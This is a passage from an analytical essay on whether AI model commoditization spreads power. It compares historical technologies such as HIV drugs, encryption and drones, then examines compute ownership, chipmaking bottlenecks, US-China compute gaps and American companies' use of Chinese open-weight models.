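Patent holders also kept their power over new drugs. Lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection, is almost 100% effective at preventing HIV. UNAIDS (2025), the United Nations' HIV programme, puts its American price as a treatment at $28,000 a year. Two generic manufacturers have agreed to sell it for prevention at $40 a year in 120 countries from 2027, under a licence from Gilead, which developed the drug and chose the countries. Only the older HIV drugs have become commodities, much as last year's AI models, but not this year's best ones, are cheap.

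Even when a pill costs $35, someone has to pay for it and a clinic has to hand it out. The United States cut its foreign aid in 2025, and the Clinton Health Access Initiative found that 8% fewer people took HIV tests in nine countries in the first half of that year. In eight countries, the number of adults dropping out of treatment rose by 10%. Commoditization took control of the price away from patent holders, but donors still had power over whether patients got the drug.

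In the United States, about nine in ten prescriptions are for generics, but the companies between manufacturer and patient are highly concentrated. Three wholesalers distribute more than 90% of medicines. Pharmacy benefit managers negotiate prices for health insurers and influence which drugs they cover. The three largest handled nearly 80% of prescriptions in 2023, up from 52% of claims in 2004, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. Even if the three were equal in size, they alone would add about 2,100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, enough to exceed the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. The same companies own the largest health insurers and many pharmacies.

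The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, warned in 2024 that pharmacy benefit managers may be profiting by inflating drug costs and squeezing independent pharmacies. The managers reply that their size helps them bargain for lower prices. Concentration among intermediaries does less harm when they have little reason to exploit it. The Global Fund is also a large intermediary, but it has no shareholders to reward and publishes reference prices for standard HIV drugs.

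### Strong encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. For most of the twentieth century, good encryption belonged almost entirely to governments and armies. Two people also had to share a secret key before they could write to each other safely. In 1976, as Kehl, Wilson and Bankston recount in *Doomed to Repeat History?* (2015), Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to scramble a message to them, and a linked private key, which unscrambles it.

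The American government treated encryption as a weapon and rarely allowed companies to export products with keys longer than 40 bits. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tries a billion keys a second would need at most 18 minutes to find the right one. A 56-bit key could take it more than two years, and a 128-bit key about 10²² years. The limit kept exported products weak enough for American intelligence agencies to break. It also weakened products sold in the United States, because many companies could not afford to make two versions.

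In 1993, the US government proposed the Clipper Chip, which would strongly encrypt telephone calls while federal agencies held a copy of every key, so that police with a court order could listen in. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, discovered in 1994 that users could get around the surveillance mechanism. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze recalls another objection, that companies had little reason to buy expensive encryption chips when ordinary computers were becoming fast enough to encrypt with software.

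Philip Zimmermann had already released such software in 1991, a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). It soon spread abroad, and the authorities investigated Zimmermann for three years without bringing charges. The export rules allowed the engineer Phil Karn to freely export a book containing encryption code but not a floppy disk with the same code. In another case, a federal judge ruled in 1996 that the Constitution protects computer code as speech. By 1999, more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries were making or distributing encryption products. That September, the White House lifted almost all restrictions on exporting encryption products to ordinary customers.

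For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin asked 11 people who took part in the dispute why the government gave up its plan to hold keys. Most didn't credit free software, and thought the technology industry's fear of losing foreign customers had mattered most. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the White House's working group on encryption, called PGP "background noise". A former National Security Agency (NSA) official disagreed and thought the court rulings were the main cause. The interviews took place more than twenty years later, and several participants had reputations to protect.

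Published algorithms probably mattered indirectly, by letting American companies argue that export controls would drive their customers to foreign rivals, who could already build strong encryption from public research. If the mathematics had stayed secret, the controls would have protected the American lead instead of threatening it. But the companies also had to want the controls gone. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer in the early 1990s, told Jarvis and Martin that privacy groups usually won when allied with Silicon Valley but were much weaker alone.

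Governments found ways around the encryption they could no longer control. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described PRISM, an NSA programme that collected emails, photos and chats from large internet companies. Google and Apple denied taking part. Under another programme, BULLRUN, the NSA worked to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption products. These methods took more effort than reading weakly encrypted messages, but they did not require the public's consent.

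Governments can also pressure companies that provide encryption. Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to a customer's cloud storage on the customer's devices, so Apple cannot read the files. Britain secretly ordered Apple to retain the ability to read them, and in February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature from British users. Constantin (2026), in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*, reports that Britain later limited its demand to users in the UK and that Apple challenged it again. On November 19, 2026, a tribunal confirmed for the first time that the government had given Apple such an order, according to Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. The tribunal will consider in 2027 whether the order was lawful.

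Platforms can withdraw encryption without being ordered to. In 2023, Instagram introduced optional end-to-end encryption, which hides messages even from the company that carries them. Its owner, Meta, announced in March 2026 that it would drop the feature, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted*. Meta's stated reason was that few people had turned it on, according to Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back*.

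Nobody can withdraw the encryption algorithms, so a British iPhone owner can still encrypt a file with free software before uploading it, and an Instagram user can move a conversation to another app. But most people use whatever protection their phone or messaging app provides, and the companies that make these products choose that protection.

### Small drones

A small drone is made mostly of civilian parts: batteries, electric motors, and cameras and sensors that the smartphone industry made cheap. Some drones run on free software written by hobbyists. In 2016 and 2017, Islamic State fighters in Iraq used commercial drones to drop grenades on soldiers. Few armed groups without an air force had been able to do anything similar before then.

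Ukraine has used such weapons on a far larger scale since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. A first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers into the target using a live video feed, costs roughly $500. Even if nine out of ten miss, each hit costs about $5,000, and the target may be a tank worth several million. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60% to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and attacked bombers at several air bases, one of them more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20.

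Manufacturing did not spread as widely. The Chinese company DJI's share of the world's civilian drone market is commonly put at 70% or more. Ukraine assembled about two million drones in 2024 by its own count, but relied heavily on China for motors, batteries and magnets. China tightened its export controls on drones and their parts in 2023 and 2024. In October 2024, it imposed sanctions on Skydio, a leading American drone maker, which then limited customers to one battery per drone. An army loses drones every day and needs replacements, so its suppliers keep their power over it.

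Cheap drones helped Ukraine defend itself, but they also helped insurgents and criminals. Mexican drug cartels use them to drop explosives on rivals and villages. In August 2025, a drone attack on a police helicopter in Colombia killed at least a dozen officers, and the government blamed former members of the FARC guerrilla movement. Sellers of drone motors can't easily screen out dangerous customers, because the same motors go into drones that film weddings. Critics of open AI models fear that wider access to AI will create new dangers in a similar way.

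Large armies soon bought small drones too, and Russia now makes them in huge numbers. In Myanmar, rebels used commercial drones to attack the army after the 2021 coup, but the army later acquired many more and used them against the rebels. Small forces kept the ability to strike, but any advantage drones gave them over richer opponents didn't last.

### Four conditions

Four conditions might explain why power spread in some cases and moved to a new bottleneck in others. Newcomers may have been able to enter the neighbouring layer, such as operating systems for computers or wafers for solar panels. The product may have been cheap to make as well as to use. Network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it, may have been weak. And the law may have forced the holders of a technology to share it or connect with competitors.

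| Technology | Could newcomers enter the neighbouring layer? | Cheap to make? | Weak network effects? | Did law force access? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | Rarely: operating systems, processors | Yes, to assemble | No | Very little | Power moved to Microsoft and Intel |
| Linux and Android | Rarely: clouds, app stores | Yes, to copy | Clouds yes, app stores no | Late, in Europe | Power moved to cloud companies and Google |
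| Internet protocols | At first, then rarely: search, social networks, broadband | Yes | No | Yes, for telephone lines in the 1990s | Power spread, then moved to platforms |
| Solar panels | Rarely outside China: wafers, polysilicon | No | Yes | No | Generation spread, manufacturing did not |
| HIV medicines | Partly: ingredients, distribution | Yes | Yes | Yes, through India's patent law | Buyers gained power, but supply is mostly Indian |
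| Encryption | Software yes, large platforms rarely | Yes | Algorithms yes, messaging apps no | No, but the US lifted its restrictions | Power spread, but platforms choose the defaults |
| Small drones | Rarely: motors, batteries, magnets | Yes, to assemble | Yes | No | Striking power spread, parts manufacturing did not |

Weak network effects are the trait most closely associated with dispersed power. Solar panels, HIV medicines, encryption algorithms and drones work just as well if the neighbours use a different brand, whereas Windows, Android's app store and Facebook attracted users largely because many other people already used them. Cloud computing is an exception. Its network effects are fairly weak, but three companies still hold most of the market because data centres are so expensive.

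Whether power stayed concentrated after a product spread depended partly on how hard it was to enter neighbouring layers of the supply chain. Any competent programmer could write encryption software, so no supplier could cut users off from it. Few countries could quickly build a solar wafer industry or replace the Chinese magnets used in drones, so China kept its power over solar manufacturing and drones.

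Low start-up costs for manufacturers were not enough to disperse power. Small companies could assemble PCs, but Microsoft and Intel still took most of the profit. Users could also benefit from products that required enormous factories, such as solar panels, which gave millions of people their own electricity.

Laws that forced access helped when they removed a particular obstacle. India's patent law let manufacturers copy HIV drugs, and rules for American telephone companies helped thousands of internet providers start. Drones and encryption spread without any such law, though encryption needed the American government to stop restricting it.

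Solar panels and drones fit the four conditions least well, because power over their use spread while power over their supply stayed concentrated. The two differ in how often users need to go back to the supplier. A solar panel works for decades and a copied algorithm works indefinitely, but an army needs more drones every day, just as a patient needs more pills every month.

On these four conditions, frontier AI models look most like solar panels. Customers can switch between models fairly easily, which suggests weak network effects. But models cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to develop, few companies can enter the neighbouring market for AI chips, and no law forces developers to share their models. The comparison suggests that many people would use models but few would control their supply.

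### Tim Wu's cycle

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in *The Master Switch* (2010) that dispersal in information industries tends not to last. He describes a cycle in which an industry starts open, with amateurs and many small companies, and ends up closed, under the control of one company or a few. After Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents expired in the 1890s, thousands of independent telephone companies sprang up in the United States. AT&T, the successor to Bell's company, then bought many of them and brought the rest into its system. Amateurs filled the airwaves in the early days of radio, before a few national networks came to dominate it. Hollywood's studios gained control of a film industry that had been full of independent producers.

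In Wu's account, customers often welcome the closed system at first because it is more reliable and easier to use. The dominant company then holds back inventions that threaten it, until a new technology or the government breaks its control. Wu proposed that no company should do more than one of these: produce information, own the networks that carry it, or control the tools for reaching it. The internet's shift from thousands of access providers to a few dominant platforms fits the cycle well.

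Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who generally opposes regulation, objected that governments did much to close these industries. Regulators helped sustain AT&T's monopoly. In 1955, the Federal Communications Commission let AT&T ban the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece so that others in the room could not overhear. A court overturned the decision the following year. Wu tells this story too, so he and Thierer disagree mainly about what drives the cycle. If regulation often helps established companies, rules meant to keep AI open could protect the companies they were supposed to restrain.

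The cycle is also hard to disprove, because Wu gives it no fixed length. Encryption algorithms have remained open in the quarter-century since the United States lifted its controls, and no company owns email, but a supporter of Wu's theory could reply that they have not closed yet. The theory is more useful as a warning that an open industry can close than as a prediction that it will.

### How far seven cases can be trusted

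These seven cases are not a random sample of technologies, and bottlenecks leave more evidence than quiet dispersals of power do. Microsoft's power led to a famous trial, and Google's led to eight years of litigation in Europe. Salt once gave governments great power, and rulers from France to British India raised money by controlling its sale. Today it is so cheap and widely available that hardly anyone thinks of it as a case of dispersed power. A list of famous technologies therefore probably makes commoditization look more likely to create bottlenecks than it is.

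The apparent link with network effects could also be a coincidence. If someone filled in the table's yes-or-no answers by tossing a coin, the answers for any one condition would have a 1 in 128 chance of matching all seven results. But several answers are matters of judgement, such as whether Linux and Android together have weak network effects. If three of the seven answers for each condition could reasonably go either way, only the other four have to match, and the chance of that is 1 in 16. With four conditions to try, the chance that at least one appears to fit is 1 − (15/16)⁴, or about 23%. The real risk is higher, because the conditions came from looking at the same cases they are supposed to explain.

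The results also depend on how one measures power. For PCs the evidence was mainly profits, for solar panels it was shares of manufacturing, for HIV medicines it was prices, and for drones it was destroyed equipment. HIV medicines would have looked as concentrated as solar panels if judged by shares of manufacturing, because over 94% of generic treatments came from India. Judged by price, solar panels would have been a major success of dispersal.

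Most of the seven cases concern market power or gatekeeping, so they offer little evidence about exclusive capabilities. Only encryption and drones involved abilities that a few governments had largely kept to themselves. After losing their monopoly, those governments adapted by getting data from internet companies or buying drones of their own. AI models can increasingly help their owners invent the next version, which neither encryption nor drones could do. Better encryption in 1990, for example, could protect a government's secrets but did not help its mathematicians widen their lead.

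## Compute when everyone has the same model

A frontier model needs expensive chips, and someone with more chips can run more copies of it. If a ministry and a town council download the same model and the ministry has a thousand times as much compute, the ministry can get roughly a thousand times as much work done. Encryption is different because any computer can run the algorithm, so it protects a small firm's files as well as an army's.

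### A holder's share of the work

How much work a holder gets from AI depends on how much compute it has and how much its model does with each unit. Multiplying the two gives the holder's output, and dividing that by everyone's combined output gives its share of all AI work:

share of work = (own compute × own model's productivity) ÷ (sum of compute × productivity over all holders)

Suppose a company has 10% of the world's compute and an exclusive model that does three times as much work per unit of compute as anyone else's. Its output is 10 × 3 = 30, everyone else's is 90 × 1 = 90, and its share of total output is 30 ÷ 120, or 25%. If the others get an equally good model, the company's share of output falls to 10%, the same as its share of compute.

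A company with 50% of the compute and a model twice as productive as everyone else's would do 67% of the work (100 ÷ 150). With equal models it would do 50%, losing a quarter of its share, whereas the smaller company would lose three-fifths. Commoditization therefore weakens a group more if its power comes from a better model than if it comes from having much of the world's compute.

The formula assumes that twice as many copies do twice as much work. This is roughly true of reading intercepted emails. But a thousand copies of a model may all miss a flaw in a computer system that is too subtle for one copy to find, so having equal models can matter more than the formula implies. Shares of compute also matter less when someone needs only a fixed amount of work. A hospital that wants help with discharge letters needs only enough compute for that task, however much Google has. Shares matter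 most in contests, such as when attackers and defenders search the same software for flaws.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, using Nvidia's H100, a 2022 AI chip, as the unit. A chip that can perform twice as many simple calculations per second as an H100 counts as two. By the end of 2025, the world's chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents.

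Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at that point, up from 63% in early 2024. Their share kept rising after DeepSeek released its strong open model in the middle of that period. Google alone owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that governments and universities owned a shrinking share of the largest systems.

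These figures are estimates from company accounts, analysts' reports and data on large data centres, and they omit some owners. They also compare chips only by rated speed, which may understate how well newer hardware runs AI agents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Whoever has the newest chips may therefore be able to run a larger share of the world's agents than their share of H100-equivalents implies.

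### Owning, renting and using

Owners do not use all their chips themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, while Google rents out much of what it owns. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers used for research, training and serving customers in December 2025. The table also gives each developer's share of the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running by then.

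| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of 16 million | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% | Meta |
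| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% | xAI |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million in operation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the 16 million by assuming that chips start running three months after they are sold. If they take six months, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers used about half. In May, Epoch AI judged that they probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models, image generators, robotics, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social networks.

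OpenAI could do about 11% of the world's AI work if everyone had equal models, and about 20% if its model were twice as productive as everyone else's. In practice it has less compute for this work, because it spent roughly half of its 2025 compute on research and training new models.

A company that owns chips decides who gets to use them once the current contracts end. A company that rents chips decides which model to run on them and which customers to serve. A business that uses the model through an API has neither kind of control, so both the developer and the owner of the chips the developer rents can interrupt its service. If the business switches to an open-weight model on rented chips, the developer can no longer cut it off, but the owner of those chips can.

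Some AI developers rent chips from their competitors. By May 2026, Anthropic had agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for part of its Colossus 2 data centre and all of Colossus 1, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic also rents chips from Google. Either company could decline to renew, and Anthropic would then have to find other chips or serve fewer people with the same model. The rent gives both companies a strong reason to continue, but it would not protect Anthropic from a US government order, since both are American.

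Buying chips gives more protection than renting them, and a chip stays useful for years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* finds that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip came out a median of 3.9 years after the chip. A company that could not buy more chips would fall behind much more slowly than one that could not get new models.

The gap between ownership and use also gives a large owner a reserve of compute. DeepMind used about 10% of the world's running compute, but its parent, Google, owned about a quarter of all the compute sold. Google has little reason in ordinary times to take the rest back from its cloud customers and advertising systems, because it would break contracts and lose revenue. In an emergency, it could take that compute back, or the American government could try to force it to, even if everyone else had an equally good model.

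The use of compute may soon become more concentrated too. OpenAI's computing power has quadrupled each year, while the world's tripled in 2025. Epoch AI considers a hypothetical case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and both growth rates continue. The two companies' share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Such growth would require enormous investment and may well slow. It also depends on customers continuing to choose their models. If models became interchangeable, the same spending could support many developers and hosts. Commoditization could therefore spread the use of compute even if the same few companies owned the chips.

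### The companies that make the chips

Hyperscalers depend on suppliers whose markets are more concentrated than their own. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's chips provided over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity. Google, Amazon and AMD also design AI chips, but like Nvidia they rely on TSMC to make them. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). ASML is still the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

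Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* gives SK Hynix 50% of sales in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, with rounding. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index for these shares is about 3,900, down from about 4,800 a year earlier but still more than twice the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. Samsung may since have taken the lead, though buyers would still have the same three suppliers. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung outsold SK Hynix in the third quarter, by $8.7 billion to $7.6 billion.

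The memory makers' profits show how scarce their product is. In the quarter when Anthropic made an operating loss on $17 billion of revenue, SK Hynix had about $75 billion in revenue and an 80% operating margin, according to Hsiao (2026), *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*. That margin includes sales of ordinary memory for phones and computers, whose price has also risen sharply.

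According to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, TSMC reportedly turned down requests for more capacity even from Nvidia, as well as from Broadcom, which helps Google design its chips. TSMC also reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even when others would pay more. A newcomer with a good chip design and the money to produce it could therefore still be unable to get capacity.

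High profits should attract new manufacturers, but memory makers have gone bankrupt before by building too much capacity. There were more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, and now there are three. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. Much of the new capacity will belong to the existing suppliers, because customers are helping them expand. Epoch AI mentions reports that large customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and ASML machines. Hyperscalers have also committed nearly $2 trillion to secure hardware and memory, including $811 billion from Google (Shilov, 2026, *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory*). The shortage may end in a few years, which would make chips cheaper, but the same companies would probably still be making them.

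### The United States and China

Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, but they have far less compute than American companies. Epoch AI estimates that they owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the four largest American hyperscalers. The figure excludes smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. An estimated 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by then, and adding the median estimate of 660,000 would raise China's share to 8% or 9%.

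Another estimate, reported in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is based on where the chips are, regardless of who owns them. Customs and production records suggest that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, leaving about 18% for the rest of the world.

If everyone had the same model, chips in the United States could do about seven times as much work as those in China. China would need a model seven times as productive to match that, and publishing the weights would remove that advantage. When Alibaba releases a Qwen model, American companies can run many more copies of it than Chinese companies can.

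The gap in chip production is widening. In 2026, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make an estimated 1.5 million of them and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are also much faster, its output is equivalent to 23 million H100s, while Huawei's is equivalent to 880,000, less than 4% as much. Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory as Huawei's main obstacle. American export controls stop Huawei from buying it legally from the three main suppliers, and Chinese manufacturers make very little. If Huawei has only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

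Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips, but its data centres are still small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the company's site in Inner Mongolia had 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, about 7% of the number at Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Construction under way should bring the site to 141,000 by early 2028.

A political decision could narrow the gap faster than Chinese industry can. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, another American think tank, calculates that if the United States let Nvidia export three million H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Washington thus still has considerable power over how much AI work China can do, despite Chinese open-weight models.

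### More efficient models

If a new technique doubles the work everyone's model does per unit of compute, it doubles both each company's output and the total, so a company with 10% of the compute still does 10% of the work. Large stocks of chips therefore remain important, despite hopes raised by DeepSeek's low training costs that efficient models would make them less so.

Greater efficiency makes each task cheaper, but it hasn't made chips cheaper to rent. CNAS found that renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than several years earlier because demand had grown faster than efficiency. Token prices could still fall because each hour on a chip produced more tokens.

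A lower price can still make people more independent. The hospital with the discharge letters may be able to run an efficient model on a single server of its own, which no cloud company can switch off. Efficiency helps people who need a fixed amount of work done, but it doesn't help them catch up with a rival who has the same technique and more chips.

### Models on local machines

Running models on laptops does reduce the concentration of compute, because millions of people own the processors. If a new laptop is 2% as fast as an H100, a billion of them would equal all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. But their owners could not easily combine them, because AI chips working on one large task must exchange data constantly over very fast connections.

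The largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, need more memory than an ordinary laptop has, so people who run models locally have to choose much smaller ones. The AI boom is also making their machines more expensive. Some memory prices rose by more than 600% in 2025, partly because the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips takes three to four times as many silicon wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory. CNAS cites forecasts that the personal computer market would shrink by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026. For now, local machines give their owners secure access to modest models, but most of the world's AI work still happens in data centres.

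### Rival chips

Google's own chips, called TPUs, have reduced its dependence on Nvidia. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about 2 million H100-equivalents. Other large cloud companies are also spending a smaller share of their money with Nvidia. In the June quarter, Nvidia received 26.8% of what the five largest spent on property and equipment, down from 33.2% three quarters earlier (Chen 2026, *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia than it did one year*). Some of the decline may reflect higher spending on buildings and memory.

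This competition weakens Nvidia's market power and could lower the price of compute, but it has not spread ownership. Epoch AI found that Google was the world's largest owner of compute, with 5 million H100-equivalents, almost 4 million of which were TPUs. The competition does not spread manufacturing either, because TSMC makes both TPUs and Nvidia's chips, and both need memory from the same three companies. Huawei's chips come from a mostly separate supply chain, but Huawei makes too few to change the world total much.

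TPUs would do more to disperse ownership if Google's customers could buy them. Broadcom planned to sell some directly to outside companies such as Anthropic, according to Epoch AI (2026). Anthropic would then control chips that it now has to rent, although this would move compute from one very large company to another.

### New clouds

Specialised AI clouds, or neoclouds, such as CoreWeave can directly reduce the concentration of compute ownership, and they give a company with an open-weight model more places to run it. The Information's *Nvidia’s Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* explains that Nvidia invests in neoclouds because a handful of buyers account for a growing share of its sales, and some of them may cut back.

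*Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data centre products in the third quarter of its 2027 financial year, while neoclouds and frontier developers bought $47.5 billion, or 44.1% of the total. These figures make ownership look more dispersed than it is, because they omit the chips that hyperscalers design for themselves. The hyperscalers' share of all compute rose by eight percentage points during 2024 and 2025, even though neoclouds were already growing.

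Much of the neoclouds' capacity also goes to the largest companies. CoreWeave rents chips to OpenAI and Meta, and Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and passes it on to its own customers. Neoclouds rely on Nvidia for both chips and financing. The combined share of Nvidia's sales going to neoclouds and frontier developers fell from 45.3% to 44.1% in one quarter as Nvidia tightened its terms. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, argues that this will make Nvidia more dependent on the hyperscalers, which are designing chips to replace Nvidia's.

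## Having a model and being able to make the next one

Open weights spread the power to use a model much more widely than the power to build its successor. A company with a copy of Kimi K3 and its own servers can use the model for as long as the servers last, and nobody can raise the price or cut the company off. But when a better model appears elsewhere, the company can't build one to match it and has to wait until Moonshot AI or another developer publishes one.

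Users can improve a downloaded model within limits. Airbnb could train Qwen on old customer service cases until it handled refunds better. But to build the next generation of Qwen, Airbnb would need the training data and code that developers usually withhold, researchers who know how to use them, and far more compute.

### Why few companies make frontier models

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra studied the market for these models in 2024. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of their paper, explains that high pre-training costs and relatively low running costs favour large companies. Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion on equally good models, and one has 100 million customers while the other has 10 million. Development costs the larger company $10 per customer and the smaller one $100, so the smaller company has to charge more or lose money.

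Copying the weights costs almost nothing, so a developer with enough chips can serve any number of customers without paying for development again. It can also sell the same model to programmers, editors and hospitals. But the cost of entering the frontier market keeps rising. Korinek and Vipra found that the compute used to train frontier models had grown 4.1-fold a year for 15 years. Three more years at that rate would multiply it by about 70, although cheaper and faster chips would offset part of the increase in cost.

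The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Researchers first test ideas in many smaller runs, most of which yield nothing useful, and together these can use far more compute than the final run. DeepSeek's well-known $6 million figure, for example, excludes the cost of these experiments. A newcomer that could afford only the final run would not know how to set it up unless it could learn from methods that others had published.

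In October 2024, the market still looked very competitive. Fourteen companies had models better than the original GPT-4, and some observers thought the leading developers were barely covering their running costs. Korinek and Vipra nevertheless saw a real risk that the market would end up with one or a few companies. Competition can cause this, as when 01.AI gave up pre-training very large models after China's price war. Commoditization can therefore leave fewer companies producing models even as the number of users grows.

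### Who supplies open-weight models

The best record of who makes open models comes from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyses 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Several of the researchers work at Hugging Face, which gave them access to its internal logs.

Raw download counts are misleading, because some software repeatedly fetches old models without anyone using them. The researchers counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. For their main comparisons, they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old.

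Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022, but only a marginal share by 2025. The share from companies of all kinds fell from about 70% to 37%, while the share from people with no listed affiliation rose from 17% to 39%. Much of this change followed the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that thousands of hobbyists adapted to particular artistic styles.

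Concentration began to rise again in 2025, this time around Chinese companies. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese models had 17.1% of downloads and US models 15.8%, the first time China had led. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team alone had 14%.

Three groups that mostly repackage other developers' models had over 22%. They convert a model into formats that suit particular software, or store each weight with less precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine. The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, more than DeepSeek and Qwen combined. Longpre and colleagues compare these intermediaries to cloud providers, because they influence which models ordinary users can run. But they depend on others to train the models. A repackaged copy of Qwen counts towards the intermediary that uploaded it, so China's share of the models that people were actually running may have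 been higher than 17.1%.

Downloads are an imperfect measure in other ways too. A company may download a model once and use it to serve millions of customers, and other downloads may never be used. People who reach an open model through a hosting service don't appear in the figures at all. The median downloaded model in 2025 had only 406 million parameters, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, so the study mostly describes models far below the frontier. Longpre and colleagues recommend using their data for broad trends rather than exact measures of concentration. They also cite research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue that found closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue.

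The study provides good evidence that many people adapt and share open models, but much less that many people can make a frontier model. By 2025, the strongest open models came largely from a few Chinese companies.

### American companies and Chinese models

In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on this dependence. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, though much of this use is hard to track. The models are cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier, and the committees found no American open-weight model that could compete on both price and performance.

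The committees examined Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb's customised versions of Qwen run on US servers and handle about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

The chairmen compare these models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which was cheap and worked, so small American carriers kept buying it after a 2012 warning from Congress. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing Chinese models later could likewise take years and cost taxpayers billions.

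The comparison is weak for models already in use. A copy of Qwen on an American server needs no spare parts or updates from Alibaba, and Airbnb can switch to another model fairly easily. The model could still contain a hidden flaw or backdoor, which is a reason to check it but doesn't give Alibaba a way to switch it off.

The comparison is stronger for future models. The committees describe open releases as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and conclude that the "monetization phase has begun". Alibaba can't start charging Airbnb for weights Airbnb has already downloaded, but it could charge for the next version or keep it closed. Airbnb would then have to pay, find another supplier or keep using an ageing model. If no other open-weight developer were close to the frontier, Airbnb's alternatives would mostly be closed American models.

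The report's main remedy is to build an American alternative, which Congress was already working on before the report appeared. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Companies that could choose between American and Chinese suppliers would be less exposed to a decision in either country, but a campaign that only discouraged them from using Chinese models would leave them with fewer suppliers.

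### Why developers might stop publishing

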